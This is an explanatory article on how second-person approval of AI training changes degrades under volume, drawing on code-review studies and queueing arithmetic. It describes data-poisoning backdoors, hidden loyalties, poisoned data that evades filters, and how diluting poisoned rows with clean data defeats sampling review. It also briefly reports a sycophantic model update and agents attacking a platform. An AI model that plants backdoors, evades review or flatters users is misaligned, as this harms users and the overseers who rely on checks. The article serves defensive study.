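# Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping in the review of AI training runs

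## What the second approver of a training run is asked to check

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that occurs when people must approve many requests, nearly all of them sound. Hospitals, banks and software companies have long known the problem, since they require a second person to confirm certain doses, payments or code changes. It now also concerns companies that build large AI models. They change their models constantly, and some require a second person to approve each change so that neither a mistake nor a dishonest employee can alter a model unnoticed. A second person who approves without examining anything is rubber-stamping, and the approval then gives no protection. Little is public about how these approvals work inside AI companies, so most of the evidence on how scrutiny declines comes from other fields and needs some care when applied to AI.

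### Training and training changes

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the examples in a dataset. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, an account of Google's practice, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) explain that training reduces the loss, which measures the remaining gap. A training run is one training job on a company's computers.

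Developers first train a model in a long, general run on a large amount of text. The training that follows, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves, such as what it refuses, how it writes code, and how readily it agrees with the user. Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. (Chaudhuri and colleagues use the word more narrowly than is now usual, for updating only the last few computations in the model.) In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

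Nobody can read the result off the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that no human can analyse them to predict what a model may do, and that watching the model reveals its behaviour on only a small fraction of possible inputs. So someone who wants to know what a run will do to a model has good reason to look at what goes into the run. A training change is any change to those inputs that affects what the model learns. It can have four parts:

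- Data: the examples themselves. The questions are where they came from, who or what wrote them, and whether the file holds anything that the description leaves out.
- Reward: the rule or grader that hands out scores. An error here teaches the wrong lesson over and over. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concerns a real one. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the graders had by accident scored the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out on the way to an answer. Developers try to avoid this, because a model that earns points for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and the people who monitor it then learn less from reading it. The reviewer, from a group that researches AI safety, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.
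- Settings: which saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) the run starts from, how heavily each dataset counts, how long the run lasts.
- Code: the scripts that load, filter and reformat the data. A filter that drops the wrong rows alters a dataset as surely as an editor would.

### One request, from proposal to release

In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer notices that her company's chat model gives poor answers about tax forms. She directs an AI agent to write 6,000 example conversations, saves them as a dataset, and prepares a settings file that names the dataset and the starting checkpoint. She is the author of the change, although the agent wrote nearly all of it. She then opens a request for a second person's approval, with a short description, the settings file and a link to the data.

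The second approver, a colleague, can read the forty lines of settings in a minute or two. He cannot read 6,000 conversations, so he opens a dozen, finds them sensible, and approves the request. Those dozen may be the only ones any human ever reads. The job runs overnight and produces a new checkpoint. Automatic tests show that its tax answers are better than the old one's, so the team adds the dataset to the mix for the next version of the model, along with many other people's work. That version goes through its own tests and a safety review, and then the company releases it to the public.

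Even when an approver reviews a run honestly and carefully, its data or code can change afterward. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that version control for datasets is immature, so cleaning, copying or extending a dataset can change its contents without giving it a new version number. Training often involves ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, and many training libraries let engineers add new data or code to a run that has already started. If the request identifies the tax dataset only by name, and the dataset's author adds 200 conversations the afternoon after the approval, the approval on file covers conversations that the approver could not have seen.

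### Mistakes and insiders

A second approver is there to catch mistakes, such as duplicated data, a grader with a reversed score, or the wrong checkpoint. They are also there to stop an insider with legitimate access from secretly altering a model's behaviour. Banks require two people for certain transactions for much the same reasons, and call this the four-eyes rule.

The two purposes require different checks. An author who has made a mistake wants it found. Her description is honest, even if it is wrong, so the approver can rely on it to learn what she intended and check whether the change does that. A malicious insider writes the description to mislead, and if the company's rules let him choose, he will pick a busy colleague at a busy hour. To catch him, the approver has to check the description against the data. A hurried approval has almost no value against mistakes, but it has some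 against an insider, because he still has to show the request to another person and leave a record.

The insider's most ambitious goal would be a hidden, or secret, loyalty. A model with a hidden loyalty does ordinary work for everyone but quietly favours one person, company or state when it gets the chance. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish this from a basic backdoor, which links a trigger, such as a particular phrase, to some harmful behaviour. A coding assistant with a backdoor might insert security holes whenever it recognises government code. A model with a sophisticated hidden loyalty would need no trigger. It would look in every situation for ways to advance the interests of whoever it was loyal to, and conceal that it was doing so.

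Banerjee and Aarne say that basic backdoors are already feasible. They judged that models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for sophisticated loyalties, but expected that this could change soon. Their judgement about agency is quickly becoming outdated, given that OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, though that attack is not evidence of loyalty to anyone.

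One altered dataset might be enough because a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than written rules. Examples of one kind, mixed into a file about something else, can teach a habit that appears only in the situation those examples share. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Outsiders can place text on the public internet and hope that it ends up in a general training run, but they cannot control whether it survives the filters. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to alter it, and an insider can study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that companies vet post-training data less strictly than public text, but they give no measurements.

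Reviewing the dataset before launch can catch tampering when the content of the altered examples reveals it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models on altered data to give them a narrow hidden loyalty. Tests of the finished models mostly missed the loyalty, while an automated check of the dataset picked out the bad examples. But Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, whose data looks so innocent that a language model failed to filter it out even when the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A person skimming a dozen rows would do no better. For data like this, the second approver can more usefully ask which model generated the file, on whose instructions, and whether anyone else can regenerate it.

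A junior engineer's approval is also a weak check on a change that the chief technology officer wants. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as insiders who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the review itself.

### Who recommends or requires a second person

Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization, which requires a second person's consent before anyone can change a training dataset, update the algorithms that filter the data, or release a model into production. For releases, they also want independent verification that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. They concede that many of their measures slow work down enough to deter companies from adopting them.

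The most exact rule comes from ordinary software. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is a set of security standards for the way organisations produce software. At Level 4, the highest in SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch, that is, a line of the code to which the organisation has attached enforced rules. The stated benefits are better code and resistance to insiders, the same two purposes as above. Several of the details answer problems in the tax example:

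- The approval applies to the final version. If the author edits the change during review, someone must review the edits as well.
- An approval holds for one context, and moving the same content elsewhere needs a fresh review.
- A trusted person is by definition a human. An organisation may exempt a trusted robot from a rule, but only automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. An AI agent working to one engineer's instructions would hardly qualify.
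- The system must give reviewers a clear picture of what accepting the change would do.

SLSA covers source code and has no rules for datasets or training jobs. An AI company could apply it directly to the scripts and settings files in a training change, but the last requirement is hard to apply to data. A programmer who alters ten lines in a large program gives the reviewer only those ten lines to read, whereas an engineer who adds 6,000 conversations gives the reviewer all 6,000. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who helped apply SLSA's ideas to AI, acknowledge that human review after every transformation of a dataset could be expensive or infeasible.

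For the development phase, RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends that companies give employees only the access their roles require, watch the training loss for anomalies, and check model code and test datasets for tampering. These controls reduce the number of people who could tamper with the model and may expose a clumsy attempt afterwards. The guide does not list a second approver among its controls for this phase.

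### What developers have said

OpenAI has said the most in recent months about how it reviews training, though mostly about whole models. On 29 September 2026 it published initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and is relied on in aviation and nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page, the guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that OpenAI suggested cleaning training datasets with AI agents as well as manual review and quality checks, keeping graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement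 learning, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". Manual review of a dataset is welcome, but it is weaker than a rule that a second person must approve every dataset before it enters training.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model advances from research to use by its own employees, and another before release to outsiders, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, OpenAI describes a mandatory evaluation of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before wider use inside the company. These reviews cover the combined result of many training changes. They can stop a model that behaves badly in the tests, but they are poorly suited to finding one dataset whose effect appears only in conditions the tests never create.

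### Two failures, neither of them fatigue

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing poor ideas. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

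People reviewed this change fairly carefully. A second approver who checked only the reward might well have passed it too, since learning from users' ratings sounds reasonable and the harm came from how the new signal combined with the rest. It is not clear that more time per request would have helped, but testing for the right problem or giving more weight to the testers' unease might have.

The second case involved a change to a system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation, rather than to training. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of the Grok account on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that the edit had circumvented its review process for prompts, and promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without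 review. Because the edit didn't change the model's weights, restoring the old text undid it. The effects of an altered dataset are much harder to undo once it has shaped the weights.

The Grok edit bypassed review. The change never properly came before the reviewers, so their care or alertness made no difference. The technical remedy is a system that blocks any change lacking the second approval, which is why SLSA requires the software holding the code to enforce the rule continuously.

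Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping occur when the approval rule is followed and the request reaches the approver. Fatigue is one cause of rubber-stamping, but an approver may also sign without reading because he trusts the author, cannot understand the change, or has a manager who wants it launched today. Changes that bypassed review have no valid approval, so a company can search for them automatically, but a rubber-stamped change does have one. If that approval is silent, meaning it has no written comment, it looks the same in the log as the silent approval of someone who spent an hour on the data and found nothing wrong.

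No AI developer is known to have published what share of training changes its second approvers accept, or how long they spend on each one. The approval rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a 99% rate could result from real scrutiny of careful engineers' work or from no scrutiny at all. It would be more useful to know how many requests each approver handles, how many minutes they spend on each, and how many known bad changes get through.

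## How many training changes there are and how long each review can take

No AI developer has published how many training changes it makes in a day, but several organisations have published records of the jobs on their computer clusters, which give a rough idea of the scale. A job is any piece of work submitted to a cluster, such as training a model, testing one or preparing data, so only some jobs are training changes.

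### Jobs on the clusters

The fullest record is three years old. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory logged the jobs on two clusters, with a total of 4,704 GPUs (the processors that do the training), from March to August 2023. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that users submitted about 684,000 jobs that needed GPUs, or some 3,700 a day. Most of these did not train a model. On one of the clusters, 92.9% of the jobs were evaluations, which test a model without changing it. Pretraining, the long first run, made up only 3.2% of the jobs but took 94.0% of the GPU time. The median job lasted two minutes, and roughly 40% of jobs failed, often because of a programming mistake such as a missing file.

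A more recent count comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of a single cluster submitted more than 28,000 training jobs in one week, or about 4,000 a day. ByteDance has many clusters, so its total is presumably much higher. Many of the jobs are similar to one another, last a few hours at most, and test some new feature. The paper also describes several teams trying post-training strategies on the same base model. If an idea brings no quick improvement, the team stops the job and tries the next one.

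Smaller developers show the same pattern. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, followed one project that used an 800-GPU cluster to adapt two openly available models to Japanese medical work. In that project, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single eight-GPU machine. Jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of the GPU time.

### Which of these jobs need a second approval

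Requiring approval only for the few big jobs would be a mistake, because GPU time is a poor guide to how much a job can affect a model's behaviour. The small jobs that Konishi and colleagues observed included dataset preparation, and a single-machine job that filters or rewrites a dataset can determine what a model later learns in a run on sixty machines. Fine-tuning jobs, which shape behaviour most directly, were mostly mid-sized, running on three to sixteen machines.

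It makes more sense to ask whether a job's output can end up in a released model. Most experiments probably never get that far. An engineer tries a setting on a small model, looks at the result and deletes the model. If she made a mistake, the company has lost some computing time. But experiments that work get promoted, as the tax dataset was after its overnight run. If the first approver skims the data because the job is only a trial, and the approver of the new version assumes somebody has already read it, nobody has checked the data.

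The number of launches is also a poor measure of the number of training changes. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. Restarting a job because a machine has broken doesn't change what the model learns, but restarting it with edited settings may. A single large job can also combine datasets from dozens of people, and adding each dataset is a training change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) avoids the problem by defining a unit of work in terms of its purpose and effect, so integrating a new dataset counts as one contribution even if it took hundreds of agent runs.

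So the published job counts do not convert into a number of training changes. A cluster with 4,000 jobs a day might produce thirty changes that matter to a released model, or several hundred. Outsiders have little prospect of finding out, since evidence about how AI companies automate their research depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies themselves, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

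### Agents that run experiments

Developers' statements from 2026 mostly describe trends. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI gives no absolute number, and notes that its computing power has also grown a great deal, so agents may not explain the whole rise. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Researchers were also handing more of the monitoring of runs to agents.

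*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, mentions a larger figure in passing. It describes a routine upgrade that began crashing "tens of thousands of training jobs", but does not say what the jobs were for or over what period they had accumulated, so the figure can't be converted to a daily rate. It also describes a safety research project in which agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, and the experiments were far from making changes to such a model.

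An approver can usually ask an honest author what a change is for and why it looks the way it does, but an author who delegated the work to an agent may not know. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. According to Bodkin and colleagues, "leading" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. They point out that the person can do all this without understanding the work. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

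### Minutes per review

The time available for each review follows from simple arithmetic:

minutes per review = reviewers × review hours a day × 60 ÷ changes a day

Suppose a company requires a second approval for 300 training changes a day, and 25 people each spend two hours a day on reviews. Together they have 25 × 2 × 60 = 3,000 minutes, or 10 minutes per change. If the number of changes doubles to 600, each gets 5 minutes. These inputs are invented, but 300 is far fewer than the 4,000 daily jobs on one ByteDance cluster. If the company required approval for that many jobs, the same reviewers would have 45 seconds for each.

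Ten minutes has to cover opening the request, working out what the change is for, checking the settings, looking at the data and writing down any questions. Because ten minutes is an average, an approver who spends an hour on one worrying dataset uses up the time for six changes. Somebody then has to rush the other five reviews or make the authors wait.

Hiring more engineers doesn't give each change more review time if engineers approve one another's changes, because each new engineer adds changes to review as well as time to review them. If each engineer reviews for two hours a day and proposes 12 changes a day, each change gets 10 minutes, whether the company has 25 engineers or 2,500. Agents reduce the time per change by increasing the number of changes each engineer proposes. An engineer who goes from one agent to four can propose far more changes, as has already happened with ordinary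 code, but still has only two hours a day for reviewing.

### When the queue nears capacity

The formula assumes that requests arrive evenly, which they don't. Reviewers can't save idle time in the morning for a rush in the afternoon, so queues become long well before the work fills all their available hours.

The simplest textbook model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and reviews of varying length. If reviews keep the reviewer busy for a share *u* of the available time, then the average wait before a review starts is the average length of a review multiplied by *u* ÷ (1 − *u*). With ten-minute reviews:

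- at 50% busy, a request waits 10 minutes;
- at 80%, 40 minutes;
- at 90%, 90 minutes;
- at 95%, 190 minutes.

These are minutes of reviewing time, so for someone who reviews two hours a day, 190 minutes takes more than a day and a half. A pool of 25 reviewers has shorter waits at the same load because each request goes to whoever is free first, but its waits also rise sharply as the load approaches 100%. In the running example, 300 changes at 10 minutes each put the load at 100%.

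Beyond that point the queue never clears. If 330 changes arrive each day and each gets the full ten minutes, the backlog grows by 30 a day, and after ten working days it equals a full day's work for all the reviewers.

When there are more changes than reviewers have time for, a company can add reviewers, make fewer changes, accept longer waits or shorten reviews. It can rarely find and train reviewers in a week, and the engineers proposing changes have their own targets and will not volunteer to propose fewer. Longer waits are possible, but engineers object to even short delays. Li and colleagues found that ByteDance's larger jobs typically took six or seven minutes to start, and the company built a system that halved the startup overhead. It did so partly because expensive GPUs sat idle during startup, which does not happen when a job waits for approval before launch. But Li and colleagues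 also say the delay slowed engineers' cycle of debugging, modifying and resubmitting jobs. Engineers who find seven minutes too long are unlikely to accept a day and a half, so reviews will probably get shorter.

The remaining option is to shorten reviews. If the team must fix the contents of the next model by Friday evening, an approver with twenty requests and an hour left has three minutes for each. If she lets some miss the deadline, the people who submitted them and perhaps her manager will want to know why, whereas nobody will complain if she approves them all on time. This pressure can lower her standards without anyone telling her to, and her hurried approvals look the same in the log as careful ones.

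Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. This will happen only if reviewers don't speed up. If they keep up by reading less carefully, no backlog will form and the company may conclude that it has no bottleneck, whereas a long queue would at least suggest that people are still reading the code.

### Why an approver cannot read a dataset like code

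Even with the full ten minutes, an approver can only sample a large dataset.

Suppose an insider has altered 250 rows in a dataset of a million, and the approver reads *n* rows chosen at random. Since 0.025% of the rows are altered, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^*n*, or about 5% for 200 rows. For a 95% chance of seeing an altered row, the approver must read about 12,000 rows. At ten seconds a row, which is quick for reading a conversation, this takes 33 hours, or two thirds of the combined daily review time of all 25 reviewers.

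In smaller datasets the same 250 rows are much easier to find. The second column below shows what an approver can expect from a ten-minute review, or 60 rows at ten seconds each:

| Rows in the dataset, 250 of them altered | Chance that 60 random rows include an altered one | Chance that 200 do | Rows to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 78% | 99% | about 120 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 39% | about 1,200 |
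| 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 5% | about 12,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.5% | about 120,000 |

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered row, a reviewer has to read about 3N/k rows, where N is the number of rows in the dataset and k is the number altered. An insider can therefore make detection harder by adding clean data, which seems to do very little to dilute the altered rows' effect on the model.

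The evidence Banerjee and Aarne cite is an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, although the largest had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

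These were pretraining runs, whereas an insider who adds a dataset is more likely to be working on post-training. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that included a trigger and received a harmful answer. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result. With a hundred times as much clean data, a reviewer would have to read up to a hundred times as many rows to have the same chance of finding a poisoned one.

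The figure of 250 comes from the pretraining runs, though, which used a different and very simple backdoor, so it doesn't establish a threshold for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as a hidden loyalty, would need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in one of their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Rows added during post-training go through less further training, which should make an insider's task easier, but this is an inference from the order of the steps and the paper does not measure it.

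The system should choose which rows an approver reads, because an author who knows that approvers open the first dozen can make sure those are clean. When someone edits a dataset, the approver should see only the rows that differ from the approved version, so that if 250 rows in a million have changed, the approver reads 250 rows instead of a million. Software can also screen every row of a new dataset, which no approver has time to do.

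All the percentages above depend on the approver recognising an altered row when she sees one. That is a reasonable assumption for these experiments, since gibberish and harmful answers are easy to spot. But with an attack like Phantom Transfer, even an approver who read all million rows would probably find nothing wrong.

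## What happened to code review when the number of changes multiplied

In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it enters the organisation's shared code. The colleague comments on anything doubtful and either approves the change or sends it back.

Code review is the closest measured parallel to the approval of training changes. In both, a person judges someone else's work between other duties, and software logs the decision. AI agents have already multiplied the number of pull requests, and researchers can use the logs to measure how reviewers responded. Code is also easier to review than a training change, because a reviewer can read every changed line and automatic tests often show within minutes whether the program still works. If reviewers struggle to keep up with code, approvers of training changes will probably do no better.

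Coding agents can greatly increase the number of changes one person submits. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) counted 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by June 2025. One developer submitted 164 of them in three days, after submitting 176 without agents over three years.

### One company that doubled its output

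*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of the effect on reviewers. It studies an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (changes added to the shared code) per engineer per month. The company paid for commercial coding tools and set no limit on their use.

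The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each developer used the AI tools. For this analysis they kept the 564 developers who had been active in at least three months, of whom 113 never used the tools. Because developers took up the tools at different times, the researchers could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after the first use, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Early adopters were already far more productive than everyone else, and this design guards against counting that difference as an effect of the tools, as a plain comparison of users with non-users would. It cannot rule out that some developers changed how they worked for other reasons in the same month that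 they took up AI.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI use itself is smaller, a factor of 1.46. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

For the reviewers it hardly matters how much of the increase AI caused. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Over the period of the study, review changed as follows:

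| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| only silent approval from humans | about 50% | about 50% |
| a review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

In the third row, silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests, but the number of pull requests tripled, so the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. That reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month, so almost all of the extra reviews were silent approvals.

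The share of pull requests merged without human review rose from 11% to 32%. If that rise and the 3.1-fold growth in volume have the same baseline, about nine times as many pull requests were merged without review as before (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

### How the company kept up

The company was trying to make more changes, but it added reviewers at about half the rate it needed. Waits grew, and at their worst in 2025, one in ten pull requests took more than about 66 hours to go from the first piece of work to the merge. Waits then shortened, but this was not necessarily a recovery.

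The average improved because fewer pull requests went through a commented human review. Among those that did, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues write that the company improved the average by "routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster".

Not all of this is approval fatigue. Late in the study, the company adopted a policy of sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so they never reached human reviewers. The silent approvals are more likely to reflect fatigue, but the records don't include reading times, and an AI tool may sometimes have already posted the comment that the reviewer would have written.

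Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI's work. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. They were about as likely to receive a human review at all. Too much trust in AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and a shortage of time is more likely. If AI companies required extra care only for AI-written changes, that would not fix a review queue that is too long.

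These findings on review are weaker than those on output. They come from one company that was unusually keen on AI, and the careful comparison between developers measured output rather than review. The researchers report trends in the company-wide review figures but do not try to estimate causes. They also tracked each reviewer's activity before and after that person adopted AI, and silent approvals again grew faster than commented reviews.

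### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public open-source repositories (collections of code) belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183%.

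Human review held up here, though it collapsed at the company. People reviewed roughly 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same as in 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But this gap appears only when every pull request counts equally, which lets the busiest repositories dominate. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the gap vanished, and both rates were 78% in June 2026. A few busy repositories that merge a lot of AI-written code with little review would produce this pattern.

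The comments show a different pattern. The table leaves out accounts that submit in bulk. The figures for lines and comments per reviewed change come from dividing the paper's monthly totals.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a human | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 77% | about 370 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| June 2026, no sign of AI | 79% | about 600 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
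| June 2026, signs of AI | 71% | about 770 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, mostly because changes got longer. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the fall in comments per line as a sign of declining attention, but some of the added length may be generated files, which are included in the line count though nobody needs to read them.

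The last column is more worrying, because reviewers left about as many comments on the AI-assisted changes as on the others, although the AI-assisted changes were over a quarter longer. The comment figures were within about a tenth of each other in every month of 2026. Reviewers seem to give each request a fixed amount of attention, whatever its size. Comments are a crude measure of attention, and the paper does not test this explanation. If it is right, an approver of training changes would open a dozen rows whether the dataset had 6,000 or 600,000.

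Accounts that submit in bulk have the lowest review rates. Bodkin and colleagues separately analyzed 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. In repositories active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so much of the fall comes from repositories that became active later. Meanwhile, the bulk accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The researchers defined the group only by volume and did not check how much of its output AI wrote, or whether the changes were routine updates that hardly needed review. Inside an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be an engineer whose agents propose datasets all day.

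These findings may not apply to AI companies, for two reasons. Open-source contributors have different incentives from employees, and the researchers could detect AI use only where a tool left a trace, such as a signature in the change's history. They found traces in 17% of pull requests by the end. That figure is a minimum, so the "no sign of AI" group includes some AI-written code.

### Evidence that review recovered

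However, some evidence suggests that human review of agents' work has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the steady rate for human-written pull requests. Perhaps people merged agents' work unchecked while the agents were new, then learned to treat it like human-written code.

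This is a real objection to the idea that volume always erodes review, but the result depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' changes get independent review more often than people's do if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if she counts as the author checking her own work.

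For training changes, the person who directs the agent clearly counts as the author, so she cannot be her own second approver. The recovery on GitHub is therefore good news for catching mistakes, since at least one person now looks at the code, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against insiders.

Agarwal and colleagues also note that a study by Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more of the agents' work and commenting less over time. That would fit approval fatigue, but also reviewers who had correctly learned that the agents were getting better.

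### What reviewers say they do

Researchers can use surveys to ask about things that logs don't record, such as how much evidence a reviewer wants before she approves. The answers are opinions and recollections, not observed behaviour.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter described low-effort AI submissions by newcomers as a major problem.

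The respondents said they had become stricter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, reports that 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. Asked what they usually do when they cannot verify an uncertain part of a change in the time available, 19.4% said they block approval if the change is human-written, and 43.9% said they do so if it is AI-written.

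This is hard to reconcile with a company where AI wrote nearly everything and silent approvals per reviewer doubled, though the two groups are different people, so neither result refutes the other. The survey also asked about human-written changes before AI-written ones, which may have led respondents to contrast the two. But I suspect the main reason for the discrepancy is that people answering such questions imagine a single pull request with nothing else waiting, rather than the twentieth that day. Even so, fewer than half said they would block an AI-written change they had run out of time to check.

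An experiment with 385 developers by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, came closer to observing behaviour. Each developer decided whether to accept a proposed code revision that was labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decision, but the complexity of the code did. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers of AI training runs could likewise approve more flawed changes when few colleagues understand them.

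### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

The best argument that lighter review does little harm comes from He and colleagues themselves. When a merged change turns out to be bad, programmers often revert it, undoing it with another pull request. If careless approvals had let more bad code through, reverts should have risen, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly.

The researchers also looked at whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days if their change was AI-labelled. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which is unrelated to faults, so they were busier overall. After accounting for this, the difference in bug fixes was too small to distinguish from chance. The result at 14 days was similar.

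So for ordinary bugs, the company may have lost little by reviewing less. Tests still ran on the code, and AI tools reviewed 84% of the pull requests by the end. Perhaps human comments had never been the main way it caught bugs. If the same is true of training changes, a company could let approvers skim low-risk requests and rely on automatic checks to catch a duplicated file or a wrong checkpoint.

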